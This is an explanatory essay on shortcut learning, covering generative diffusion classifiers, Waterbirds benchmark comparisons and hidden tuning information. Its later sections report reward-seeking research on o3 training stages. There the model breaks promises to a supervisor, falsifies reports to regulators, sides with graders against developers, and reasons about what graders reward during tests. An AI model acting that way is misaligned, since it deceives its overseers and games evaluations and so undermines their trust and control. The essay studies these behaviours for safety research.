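An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, and it can do this with a single cue. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the image given each label, so it has to account for everything in the picture. To classify an image, it uses Bayes' rule and picks the label with the largest value of

p(x | y) · p(y).

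Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models. To decide whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird, the classifier adds noise to the picture, tries to remove the noise once assuming each label, and chooses the label that gives the smaller error.

They trained every network from scratch and did not use group labels even to choose settings. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier was 79.4% accurate on the worst group, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. Its ordinary test accuracy was also higher, at 96.8% against 88.8%. It had the best results under changed conditions on all four of the other benchmarks, though sometimes with lower ordinary accuracy. In detecting toxic comments, for example, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

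Li and colleagues tested several explanations for the generative classifier's advantage. Examples that fit the shortcut soon stopped affecting an ordinary classifier's weights but kept affecting the generative classifier's throughout training. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size was not the reason. An ordinary text classifier trained to also model the text still had a worst-group accuracy of about 35%.

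A generative classifier does not receive any extra information about the task. It has a different bias, which Li and colleagues studied with a simple Gaussian version. As in the model from Ilyas and colleagues, the weight on an independent cue is its average divided by its variance within a class. Suppose that the intended cue averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the shortcut is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The shortcut then has an average of ±0.8 and a variance of 0.36. The weights are

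1/0.15² ≈ 44 for the intended cue and 0.8/0.36 ≈ 2.2 for the shortcut.

Making the shortcut ten times stronger would not increase its influence, because its weight would be ten times smaller. By contrast, the networks that Hermann and colleagues studied relied more on a cue when it was easier to extract.

The generative method needs no knowledge of the shortcut, but its advantage depends on the intended cue being the most consistent one. If the intended cue's standard deviation is 0.6, its weight falls to 2.8, about the same as the shortcut's, and in the experiments the generative method then did worse than the ordinary one. If the shortcut always matched the label, its variance within a class would be zero and its weight would have no limit.

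That assumption may not help with imperceptible patterns. In the Gaussian model, the fine measurement gets a weight of 40 because it is so consistent. Diffusion models may behave differently from this simple case, since Li and colleagues cite studies in which generative classifiers were harder to attack. But diffusion models are slow because they process each image many times for every possible label, and Li and colleagues consider this much computation impractical at present.

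### Information hidden in the tuning

Some methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then gives the examples it got wrong more weight in a second round, on the assumption that these are the cases where the shortcut fails. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network and concentrates a second one on the examples that are hard for the first. Neither method uses group labels for training, but researchers usually choose the settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on a separate set that has them. Lee and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of models tuned this way with that of models tuned using only average accuracy.

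| Method | Tuned with groups, Waterbirds | Tuned with groups, CelebA | Tuned without, Waterbirds | Tuned without, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 85.6% | 55.0% | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 24.4% |

Much of the apparent success of LfF and JTT therefore came from people who already knew the shortcut and used that knowledge to select the final network. Pretraining may also be a hidden source of information. When Li and colleagues trained from scratch and tuned without group labels, JTT's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 32.9%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

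*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels for training, only for a validation set, or not at all. *SAGE* (2026) also records which labels each method uses. On Waterbirds, it lists worst-group accuracies of 92.9% for last-layer retraining, 89.9% for group DRO, and 88.7% for DISC, which uses no group labels. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, DISC scored 73.5% and last-layer retraining 72.8%. Group labels are therefore no longer essential for a good score on these benchmarks. But researchers have used Waterbirds since 2019 and know its shortcut well, so success there is weak evidence that a method would work on a shortcut nobody has noticed.

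### When the specification is a reward

In reinforcement learning, designers convey what they want through scores instead of correct answers. The model attempts a task, and a grader, which may be a set of software tests or another model, gives the attempt a score called the reward. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

Ordinary shortcuts occur here too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game in which designers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The program learned to run to the right. This is much like the location rule for stars and moons, and moving the coin during training would make the reward for running right differ from the reward for collecting the coin.

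Their own experiments study reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model behaves exactly as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish it from a model that has learned the intended behaviour itself, the researchers created cases where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the model's users or developers want, much as a cue-conflict image sets shape against texture.

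They did not put the conflict in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. Instead, they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what each party prefers. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one style of code and the developers another. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

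rate(grader prefers the style) − rate(grader prefers the alternative),

where each rate is how often that copy writes code in the style. Many of the preferences concerned trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither choice was better in itself.

The researchers applied this to four stages of OpenAI's o3 training, using a version that had not received safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more in later stages. The difference changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

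Another experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the percentage of trials in which it broke the promise.

| Training stage | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

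In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. So the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), checks the measure on models that another organisation had trained to cheat on software tests. In one of them, the average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. This supports the measure, but the evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, and the rise was clear on only some of the coding tests, most of which were short and simple.

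Højmark and colleagues compare reward-seeking with the pneumonia classifier that seemed to recognise hospitals. In both cases, two rules earn the same score in training. The comparison does not extend to the usual remedy, which is to add training cases that distinguish the two rules.

| Case added to training | Effect on the unintended rule | Effect on the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| A waterbird on land, correctly labelled | The rule "go by the background" raises the loss | Low loss |
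| A task that the grader scores as the designers intend | Full reward for pleasing the grader | Full reward |
| A task that the grader scores wrongly | Full reward for pleasing the grader | Lower reward |

A model that correctly predicts the grader's scores gets full reward on every case the designers add, because the grader scores those cases too. The nearest equivalent in image classification would be a network that predicts the annotators' labels, including their mistakes. More labelled images could not correct such a network, because its rule differs from the intended one only on images the annotators mislabel, and training on those images would reinforce the network's rule.

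How much a model relies on a shortcut also changes with its abilities. Water in a photograph is a fixed cue, and more accurate classifiers were fooled less often by misleading backgrounds. But a model has to infer a grader's preferences, so Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as models learn more about how people train and test them.

Testing becomes harder for the same reason. An image classifier does not recognise a cue-conflict image as a test, but in some of the researchers' examples, a language model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward this. Implanting beliefs through documents avoids this problem for now, though the researchers are unsure it will work on future models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.
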